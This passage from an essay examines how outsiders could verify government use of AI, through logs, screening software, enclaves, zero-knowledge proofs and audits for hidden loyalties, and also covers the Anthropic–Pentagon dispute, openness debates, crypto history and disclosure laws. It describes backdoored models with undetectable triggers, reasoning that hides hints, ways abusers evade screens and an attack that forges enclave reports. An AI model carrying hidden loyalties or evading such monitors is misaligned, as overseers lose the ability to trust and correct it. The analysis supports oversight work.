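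They could only ask, because the majority party controls subpoenas in the House. If Trump used an ordinary commercial account, the fullest record of the conversation may also be on the servers of xAI, whose owner was in the room.

Comprehensive logs would also create risks. A record of every question that intelligence analysts ask would show a foreign spy what the analysts know and what they are missing. An agency could also search its logs for employees who had looked up how to contact an inspector. Encrypting the logs and dividing the keys between the agency and an outside body would reduce both risks. Posting cryptographic commitments outside the agency, as Frankle and colleagues propose for court orders, would make later changes to the logs detectable without exposing their contents.

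### What a supplier can see

The company that supplies a model may be unable to detect a government's misuse of it. Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on its commercial service as it happens and sometimes intervene. But government contracts often prevent this by requiring the company to retain no data, as Forethought notes.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the monitoring of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security users. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and it could not alter a deployed model or switch it off. Its ban on certain uses therefore rested only on a contract, and the company had no direct way of knowing whether the US Department of Defense complied.

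### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began pressing for an "all lawful purposes" clause in autumn 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when writing the existing rules, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

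The department argued that the government decides how the armed forces operate, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to interpret its own terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when troops needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei told the department that he had no objection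 to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

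Two courts have since reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside one designation, which rested on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's conduct did not suggest that it really feared sabotage. Hegseth threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, then declared it a danger only days later. On 2 March Michael described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat, and two days later he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

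In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains restrictions into the model, however good its motives. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the judges reasoned that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic would train those too. They also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

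Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and thought it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

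The dispute was about what the department could do with Claude, but neither side's preferred wording gave outsiders a way to check what it did. Without the logs, "no mass surveillance" is as hard to verify as "all lawful uses". A supplier that demanded to inspect the logs would be asking for more than Anthropic did, and would have to consider the risk of exclusion while the September ruling stands. The department would also have good grounds to refuse, because a company that competes for government contracts is not a neutral inspector, and its access to the logs would give foreign spies another place to look for military secrets.

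### Ten million sessions

Even if an independent inspector got the logs, they could not read them all. If each of the 2 million people who used GenAI.mil in one week of September 2026 had opened it five times, they would have produced 10 million sessions. Forethought proposes that software flag suspicious sessions to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance.

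Suppose also that 100 of the 10 million sessions are abusive, and that the screening software catches 90 per cent of abusive sessions while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag 90 abusive sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to real abuse. At 15 minutes each, checking the flags would take about 2,500 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 60 people.

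A second screen with the same error rates could reduce the pile dramatically, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Screening | Abusive sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two screens with independent errors | 81 | About 10 | 89% |
| Second screen repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |
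| Second screen makes exactly the same errors | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |

The two screens' errors are unlikely to be independent if both are language models that learned from similar data and read the same text. Both will flag a counter-intelligence officer who is investigating a senator's aide for good reason. The second screen should use different evidence to make the errors more independent. For example, one screen could read the conversation while the other checks whether the people searched for appear in an approved case file.

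Two screens also miss more abusive sessions, 19 instead of 10 in the independent case. An inspector can't estimate the number missed by reading a random sample, because 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain only about 0.02 abusive ones on average. She could instead plant invented abuses in the logs and count how many the software catches, as airport security managers do with fake weapons. This would overestimate the software's catch rate if real abusers were more careful than her invented ones. For example, an official who knows about the software can split a request into harmless-looking parts or describe a rival as a fraud suspect.

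A screen that checks one session at a time would also miss the governor's selective tax cases. An inspector would have to compare groups of taxpayers to find them. If the rival's donors made up 2 per cent of taxpayers with similar errors, an impartial selection of 400 would include about eight of them, whereas the actual selection included 360.

Forethought is nevertheless optimistic because AI systems, unlike human officials, think in writing and automatically leave records that other AI systems can examine. This is an advantage, but the written reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Logs of what a system searched, sent and changed are therefore better evidence than its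 explanations.

### Asking questions without seeing the data

An intelligence agency will resist handing its logs to anyone, and an inspector may not need them. **Structured transparency** means arranging access so that people can use information for an agreed purpose and for no other. Andrew Trask and colleagues set out the framework in 2020, and Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, applied it to AI. They divide the problem into five parts. If an inspector wants to know how many searches of citizens' messages last month lacked a judge's approval, the parts would look like this:

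- **Input privacy:** the inspector's program reads the logs, but the inspector does not.
- **Output privacy:** the answer does not give away individual cases. A count of one at a small border post might identify somebody, so the program can add a small random error to its counts.
- **Input verification:** the program confirms that these are the real logs, for instance by comparing them with commitments that the agency posted earlier.
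- **Output verification:** the inspector gets proof that the agency ran her program unaltered.
- **Flow governance:** no single party can change which questions the system will answer, because the agency and a court, say, each hold a key.

This also eases what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An inspector who can read everything an intelligence agency knows could misuse it, so someone would have to watch the inspector. Limiting the inspector to running approved tests greatly reduces that risk.

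OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for privacy-preserving audits, has tested the approach on algorithms that recommend content to users. It worked with Twitter and, through a partnership of companies and governments called the Christchurch Call, with Microsoft and Dailymotion. All three companies had agreed to take part, so the pilots show that the method can work with a willing subject. An agency that wants to hide something could refuse, or allow only questions with harmless answers.

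OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* argues that auditors want answers, not data, but this is true only of an auditor who already knows what to ask. The inspector in the governor's case would have to suspect that donors were the target before she thought of counting them. Investigators often find misconduct while reading a file for some other reason, and an inspector limited to prepared questions loses that chance. A compromise would be to let her open a few complete records, chosen at random or after an alarm, and to log that she did.

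### Checking which model is running

An accurate log of a model's answers has limited use if the agency tested one model and deployed another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A government could likewise show inspectors a model that refuses unlawful requests and use one that carries them out for its real work.

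One way to prevent this is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the data inside it and can report which program it ran. The agency loads its encrypted model and the inspector loads her encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed report that includes a hash of the model. The inspector never gets a copy of the model, and the agency can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Later, the machines that do the agency's daily work can produce similar reports, and anyone can compare the hashes to check that the model in use is the one that was tested.

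This is practical for the largest models. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. But enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses such access to read the traffic between the processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports, and could then forge the reports. A government that houses its own servers has this access, so the machines would have to be kept where an outside body can guard them.

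An agency can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model produced a given output, without revealing the model's parameters or relying on a trusted chip. The agency first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the secret parameters, *w*. For an input *x* and output *y*, it then proves that it knows parameters that match the commitment and satisfy *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the model's calculation. To produce the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a very long series of additions and multiplications, with look-up tables for steps that don't fit this form.

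Generating these proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their auditing framework on models up to MobileNet-v2, an image classifier with roughly 3.5 million parameters. Proofs for language models are possible but slow. The company Polyhedra reported in 2025 that its zkPyTorch software needed about 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take almost 21 hours to prove, and proving one such reply for each of 10 million sessions would take one machine about 24,000 years. The largest open-weight models are much larger, with around a trillion parameters.

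Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe Priveri, which divides the calculation among several parties and inserts test inputs at random to catch cheating. It took 22.1 seconds on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. But it fails if the parties collude, as agencies of one government might well do. Another framework, Immaculate, generates proofs for only a random sample of the model's answers. If an inspector checks one answer in 1,000 and the agency has used the wrong model 5,000 times, she has a 99 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), but if the agency has used it only ten times, her chance is about 1 per cent. Sampling can therefore detect an agency that has switched models entirely, but would probably miss a few targeted uses.

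Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where an inspector picks particular decisions to check. For example, a court could ask for proof that the approved model had put a certain journalist on a watch list. The proof would not show whether the model was fair or whose interests it served.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

If the model an agency declares was trained to secretly serve one person, checking that the agency runs the declared model would not reveal this. To find the hidden loyalty, an auditor has to examine the model's behaviour, parameters or training data.

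Experiments suggest that auditors can find a model's hidden goal if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

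That experiment suggests that auditors can find some hidden loyalties, but nobody can yet certify that a model has none. The teams knew that they were looking for something, and the model's goal affected its behaviour often enough to leave clues. Another model's loyalty might stay dormant until a particular phrase or event activated it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a trigger that no practical test will find, even with full access to the parameters. The proof does not cover large language models, but it is a reason not to read too much into a clean audit result.

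The department made a similar point about Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box", and one of the appeals judges used the same phrase at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The general worry is sound, but the government conceded in the California case that it applies equally to every supplier's model. The department could also test each new version of Claude before approving it. Citizens cannot test a model that their government has trained, so they would need an inspector to do it for them.

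### A government with no outside witness

When police ask a company for someone's emails, the company has its own record of the request. When Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, it at least knew which model it had delivered. A government that trains its own model or downloads an open-weight one needs no supplier, so no supplier has such information. Its staff can copy the model to a second set of machines and keep complete logs on the first. If they abused the model only on the second set, an inspector who didn't know about those machines would find valid proofs, genuine enclave reports and nothing suspicious. A developer could train a model to refuse unlogged work, but anyone who holds the parameters can retrain it to comply.

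A government's hardware provides some evidence of how much it uses AI. If a ministry owns 1,000 AI chips, they can do 24,000 chip-hours of work a day. If the logs account for only 15,000 but electricity use suggests that the chips were busy all day, the ministry would have to explain the other 9,000. This check could expose a secret programme that reads everybody's messages, but not the governor's 400 tax cases, which might need only a few hours of computing and would be lost among ordinary errors in the accounts.

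The stronger remedy is a law requiring an agency to run its models on machines controlled by a separate body, which would record every instruction the models receive. Military commanders would object that a fault or slow decision at that body could lead to deaths. This objection is serious for weapons but weak for a tax office, which could adopt the arrangement immediately. The agency would also have to be prevented from secretly buying other machines.

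Courts and citizens can also act as second parties by refusing to recognise a decision that has no entry in the log, as with the numbered tax letters. This works only when the government needs their cooperation. An official who asks an unlogged model which judges have debts, or which generals might waver, can use the answer without issuing a decision that a court or citizen could refuse to recognise.

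## Does publishing AI research limit a state's power or add to it?

Publishing AI research can do either, depending on what researchers publish. New methods and code most help whoever owns the most computers, often a government or one of its suppliers. Test results, rules of conduct and accident reports help citizens and legislatures more, because they show what officials could do with a model and what to look for. Recent disclosure laws in the United States and Europe focus on these, but they bind the companies that develop AI and mostly don't cover the governments that use it.

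### What there is to publish

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Seven of these aspects are useful to separate when the aim is to restrain a government. The rival institution in the table could be a court, an audit office or an opposition-run province.

| Published item | What a citizen gains | What a rival institution gains | What the state gains |
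|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific methods | Independent experts who understand the systems | A chance to build its own system, if it can afford the computers | The same methods, usually with more computers |
| Code | Free software | Less work to build or inspect a system | Less need for a supplier |
| Weights | A model to run on rented machines | A model that no ministry can withdraw | A model with no supplier to object to its use |
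| Measured capabilities | Warning of what officials could do | Grounds for asking questions and making rules | A guide to which systems are worth having |
| Intended behaviour | A standard for judging conduct | Something to test a model against | Notice of what a model will refuse |
| Safety findings | Warning of faults | Better tests | Safer systems, and hints for removing safeguards |
| Incidents | Evidence of harm | A reason to investigate | Knowledge of its own and its enemies' weaknesses |

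These items are hard to separate in practice. For example, a company that reports how its model broke into a computer also reveals that the attack works.

### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems: making very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

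If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom thinks this makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. But it also makes a cautious developer more likely to lose its lead. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works. With a long lead, it can wait, but in a close race, waiting would let a less careful developer overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

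The effect of publication on a state's power depends on which AI resources are scarce. If algorithms are free and hardware is the bottleneck, influence over AI will follow existing wealth and political power, because money buys computing power and governments can partly control it. Bostrom presents this as an advantage for anyone who trusts existing governments and electorates more than a laboratory that got lucky, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to restrain a government.

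If the bottleneck is a missing idea, publishing research helps small groups. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and another has 10, and each researcher is equally likely to make the next discovery. If all earlier work is public and only one discovery remains, the small laboratory has a 1 in 11 chance of making it first. If both work in secret and each must make the last three discoveries by itself, the small laboratory's chance of finishing first falls to about 1 in 150. Secrecy therefore gives larger organisations a greater advantage, and few organisations are larger than a national project.

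Bostrom expects openness about AI capabilities to help society prepare, but also to let a government see exactly when to take over a leading AI project. By contrast, he thinks publishing science and code makes such a takeover harder, because the work spreads to more places and countries. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He calls his conclusions tentative.

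Later events support several of these points. When Bostrom wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had put openness in its name. He warned that a developer could start open and close later, so early openness would not commit it to sharing advanced AI. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training method of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Other groups were reproducing parts of the work within weeks, an example of the bunching among developers that Bostrom predicted.

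His point about capabilities also looks sound. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners before a broader release so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, concern had grown that such models could find long-overlooked flaws in crucial software. In June Donald Trump signed an order seeking early government access to frontier models. The sequence doesn't prove that the announcement caused the order, and voluntary access is far from nationalisation. The episode also shows that a leading developer was still able to delay a release, though doing so sacrifices less than halting development.

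### Bohr's open world

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted openness between states, backed by inspection. He learned of the American and British atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and in July 1944 he sent President Roosevelt a memorandum about its consequences. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from this and later memoranda.

He argued that if states could prepare nuclear weapons in secret, each would have to assume that the others were doing so, a danger ordinary diplomacy could not remove. A temporary American lead might then give way to a permanent threat to everyone. To prevent this, states would have to exchange information and open their industries and military preparations to one another, which they would accept only in return for a guarantee of common security. In March 1945 he added that publishing science would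 not be enough, and that every major technical enterprise would have to be open to international control. He thought this feasible because producing the bomb's active materials requires unusual conditions that supervisors could recognise if they had a right of access.

By 1948 Bohr wanted the United States to make the first offer of full mutual openness. He told the secretary of state that the offer would do good even if other governments rejected it, because refusing would look like admitting that they lacked confidence in their own cause. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a government that controls what its citizens read can refuse without much embarrassment at home. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter's first publication in Russian, 35 years after Bohr wrote it.

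The Western governments were no keener. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to investigate Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians. Soviet spies were already inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy delayed the Soviet Union by a few years at most, and it kept American voters and nearly all of Congress from knowing about the project until the first bomb fell on Japan.

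The Soviet Union eventually did something closer to what Bohr had proposed. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes how Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. But Gorbachev wanted this openness, and Bohr had no method for opening up a government that refused.

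Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wrote in a 1964 essay quoted by the blogger johnw that Niels Bohr wanted privacy for people, but thought anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world. That distinction is still useful for AI, where it would mean opening data centres and large training runs to inspection while keeping citizens' conversations with chatbots private. Large data centres are hard to hide, as uranium plants were, but a trained model is much easier to hide than uranium because anyone who has it can copy it onto a few drives.

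### The fight over cryptography

Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which introduced the principles behind modern encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that they had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

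In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that it and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. He gave only a home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee concluded he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought a professor could survive a long court case better than a doctoral student, so Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October while they stood beside him on the stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

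Hellman had told the lawyer that the spread of computers carried a remote danger of "initially inadvertent police state type surveillance", and that the public would need strong encryption to prevent it. His concern was reasonable, and so was the NSA's worry that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break or discover that their existing codes were weak.

The government could also silence individual inventors. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or time limit and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

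In May 1978, U.S. Justice Department lawyers advised that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The department did not publish this opinion, and researchers negotiating with the NSA still lacked a copy two years later. A House committee published it in 1980. The committee found no law that gave the NSA control over public research in cryptography, and no evidence that private ideas in the field were "born classified", or secret from the moment someone thinks of them.

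Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, sought a law to restrict publication of cryptography research, but the bill failed. He then arranged for researchers to submit papers voluntarily to the agency before publication. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached agreement with the authors in both cases. Davida, who sat on the group that designed the system, opposed it as a possible first step towards compulsion. The system lasted about ten years, until cryptography had too many uses for the agency to track.

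A government that can't stop people from publishing an idea can still influence which version of it they use. The NSA had more success influencing encryption standards. While IBM was designing an encryption system that banks and businesses would use for decades, the agency asked it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone trying every key had only 1/256 as many to try as with 64 bits (2⁸ = 256). In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it, but declassified documents suggest his denial was misleading at best.

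Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption had spread more slowly than he had feared and done less damage to intelligence work. If he were deciding again, he said, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect companies' secrets. Hellman came to believe that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego without asking what was right.

The public gained strong encryption, and the tools that Frankle and colleagues used to check secret court orders came out of the same open research. But drawing lessons about AI from this case is risky. McCluskey pointed out that encryption lets users stay ahead of a government with much larger computers. Advanced AI, however, needs expensive hardware, and a government with a thousand times as many chips can do far more with the same model. Cryptography was also a small field, with a few dozen researchers publishing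 fewer than 100 papers a year. AI researchers publish thousands, so a review like Inman's would be much harder to run.

### How much does the state gain from publication?

The argument for disclosure starts with the danger of exclusive access to advanced AI, which Forethought treats as one of the main ways AI could enable a coup. Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent institutions, and publish what the systems can do, how they should behave and what the developers use their computing power for. If a parliament's audit office had the same model as the interior ministry, it could search the ministry's contracts as fast as the ministry drafted them.

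Outsiders may also notice faults that insiders miss. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they learn through tests and from customers when they are wrong about its abilities. If legislators learn that a model can sort a million people by their political opinions, they can restrict that use before a ministry buys the model.

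One objection to treating publication as a check on the state is that officials read the same research and have more computers. If a ministry has 10,000 chips and a watchdog has 100, a new method that doubles what each chip can do gives the ministry the equivalent of 10,000 more chips and the watchdog 100 more.

| Who has the method | Ministry's capacity | Watchdog's capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
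| Nobody | 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| Both | 20,000 | 200 | 100 to 1 |
| Only the ministry | 20,000 | 100 | 200 to 1 |

Publication leaves the ratio unchanged but doubles the absolute gap, from 9,900 to 19,800. Whether it should go ahead depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the ministry would have obtained the method anyway, through a contract, a spy or a legal demand, keeping it unpublished would only have hurt the watchdog. If nobody would have had the method, publication gives the ministry a new capability and the watchdog only a small share of it. A government with a large AI industry and capable spies can usually get the method anyway, which favours publication. The case for publishing is weaker when a poorer authoritarian government would otherwise have had to wait years.

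Some methods are dangerous no matter who has them. Publishing instructions for using a model to design a virus would help a terrorist who could not have worked them out alone, and would do almost nothing to restrain a state. Publication may also cause rival states to move faster, because each can see how close the other is and may decide that careful testing would take too long.

These arguments are strongest against publishing methods, code and weights. They are much weaker against publishing a model's rules of conduct, or the fact that it has malfunctioned, with technical details left out. Their strength against publishing measured capabilities is somewhere in between. Legislators can use a score to see what to prepare for without learning how to build the system, but a ministry may also use it to decide what to buy.

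### Open weights

Once a model's weights are public, a court, newspaper or opposition party can run the model without asking the developer or the government, and neither can take it back. Researchers can also examine the weights for a hidden loyalty, which they cannot do through a chat window.

The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 58 in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports that Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, ahead of all other open-weight models in the comparison. Points on an index do not convert directly into months, but in October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI used a different index to estimate that open models trailed the frontier by about three months on average.

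A watchdog can do a lot with a slightly older model, such as sorting a million pages of procurement records. The lag matters more when the watchdog and the government are working against each other, because a government with the newest system could find software flaws that the watchdog's older model can't help fix. A few months' lead might be enough for a sudden seizure of power.

Running such a model is also expensive. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university can rent that much hardware, but few households can. A ministry could use the same weights to run thousands of copies.

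Open weights are therefore best seen as a safeguard against exclusive access. They keep other institutions from depending on a government or its suppliers, but they do not equalise power or show how officials use their own copies. The safeguard also depends on companies continuing to release weights, which they may stop doing. Several of the leading open models come from China, whose government could restrict future releases.

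### Results without the model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Publishing these proofs discloses a capability in an unusually strong form, because a mathematician can verify them without trusting OpenAI or seeing the model, whereas a test score usually has to be taken on trust. The public now has good evidence that such a system exists. But the finished papers don't show how often the model failed, and they reveal little about its skill at hacking or political strategy. Outsiders also can't test how it would respond to an unlawful order. Citizens can prepare for this kind of AI, but only the company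 and anyone it shares the model with can use it.

### Early access for the government

Under Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to frontier models. A May draft had proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The government also helps choose the trusted partners that get each model next. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that agencies use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, and that the NSA has the final say.

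Governments have good reasons to test models early. If a model can break into power stations, the people who defend them need to know before criminals get the model. The government's AI testing centre already had voluntary agreements to check new models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order creates no licensing system, so a company may legally refuse, though refusing may be harder in practice. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models and that the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same.

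The public can see very little of this. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found that many details were confidential, although the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The NSA has a central role in the testing, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

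The NSA also conducts surveillance and breaks into foreign computers. An agency that receives a model to look for dangers could learn how to exploit them, and outsiders can't tell testing the model from using it. A capable model could find many software flaws in thirty days, and the agency could keep those discoveries after everyone else got the model. To reduce this concern without publishing any test questions, the government could release the framework, the names of the participating companies and the dates on which it received each model, and let an inspector check the logs of what its staff did with the models.

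### Has anyone classified AI research?

As of October 2026, there is no sign that the United States has classified the whole field of AI research at companies and universities. The benchmarking process comes closest, because it makes part of the measurement of AI secret, though not the research that produced the models. Secrecy stops developers from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to every company.

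In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that officials in the Biden administration had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had done with parts of nuclear physics. His account rests on his and his business partner's recollection of private meetings. The administration's published rules were narrower. In January 2025 it announced that companies would need licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

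The US government has legal means to go further. The law behind the secrecy order against Davida is still in force, and nuclear weapons data is secret by law even if a private citizen works it out. Treating AI research the same way would raise the constitutional problem that the Justice Department's lawyers identified in 1978. It would also be hard to enforce, since much of the research is already public and many of the researchers live in other countries. A government could more easily persuade a few leading companies to stop publishing, and competition has already led them to publish less.

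### Laws that bind developers

Several governments now require AI companies to disclose information about safety.

| Law | Main duties | Who receives the information | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety plan and summaries of their risk assessments, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The public gets the plans and summaries; the state emergency office gets the incident reports | The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government |
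| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | The duties fall on developers, not on agencies that use their models |
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them, report serious incidents and publish a summary of their training data | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The law excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

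These laws make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, and the published plans give outsiders a standard to judge it by. But the laws would rarely expose abuse by a government. California's exemption covers much of what Anthropic and the US Department of Defense argued about, since the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". If Congress has not prohibited a form of mass surveillance, a developer does not have to treat it as a catastrophic risk. In the case of the governor who had her rival's donors investigated, the tax office's supplier could have complied with all three laws without knowing about her instruction.

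Outside audits are less strictly required than disclosure. California's law requires large developers to disclose how far independent evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 does call for an external auditor, along with internal controls, a team to check those controls and a board committee. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the controls are meant to detect dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so an auditor who followed the accord exactly would have no reason to ask what an intelligence agency was doing with the model.

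Disclosure laws can also apply to the state. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has required employers, including state agencies, to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. A clerk in a state office therefore has a right to know if AI helped decide her promotion. But neither this law nor the three in the table would require an intelligence agency to tell her that it had used AI to read her messages.

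## Can insiders expose what stays classified?

Disclosure laws for AI mostly don't cover classified work, so the public usually learns of abuses there only if an insider reveals them. Insiders have exposed large secret programmes before, most famously at the NSA in 2013. US law mainly protects intelligence staff who report abuses to officials also bound to secrecy. An agency that replaces most of its staff with AI will have far fewer people who could report abuses to anyone.

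### Intelligence staff and contractors
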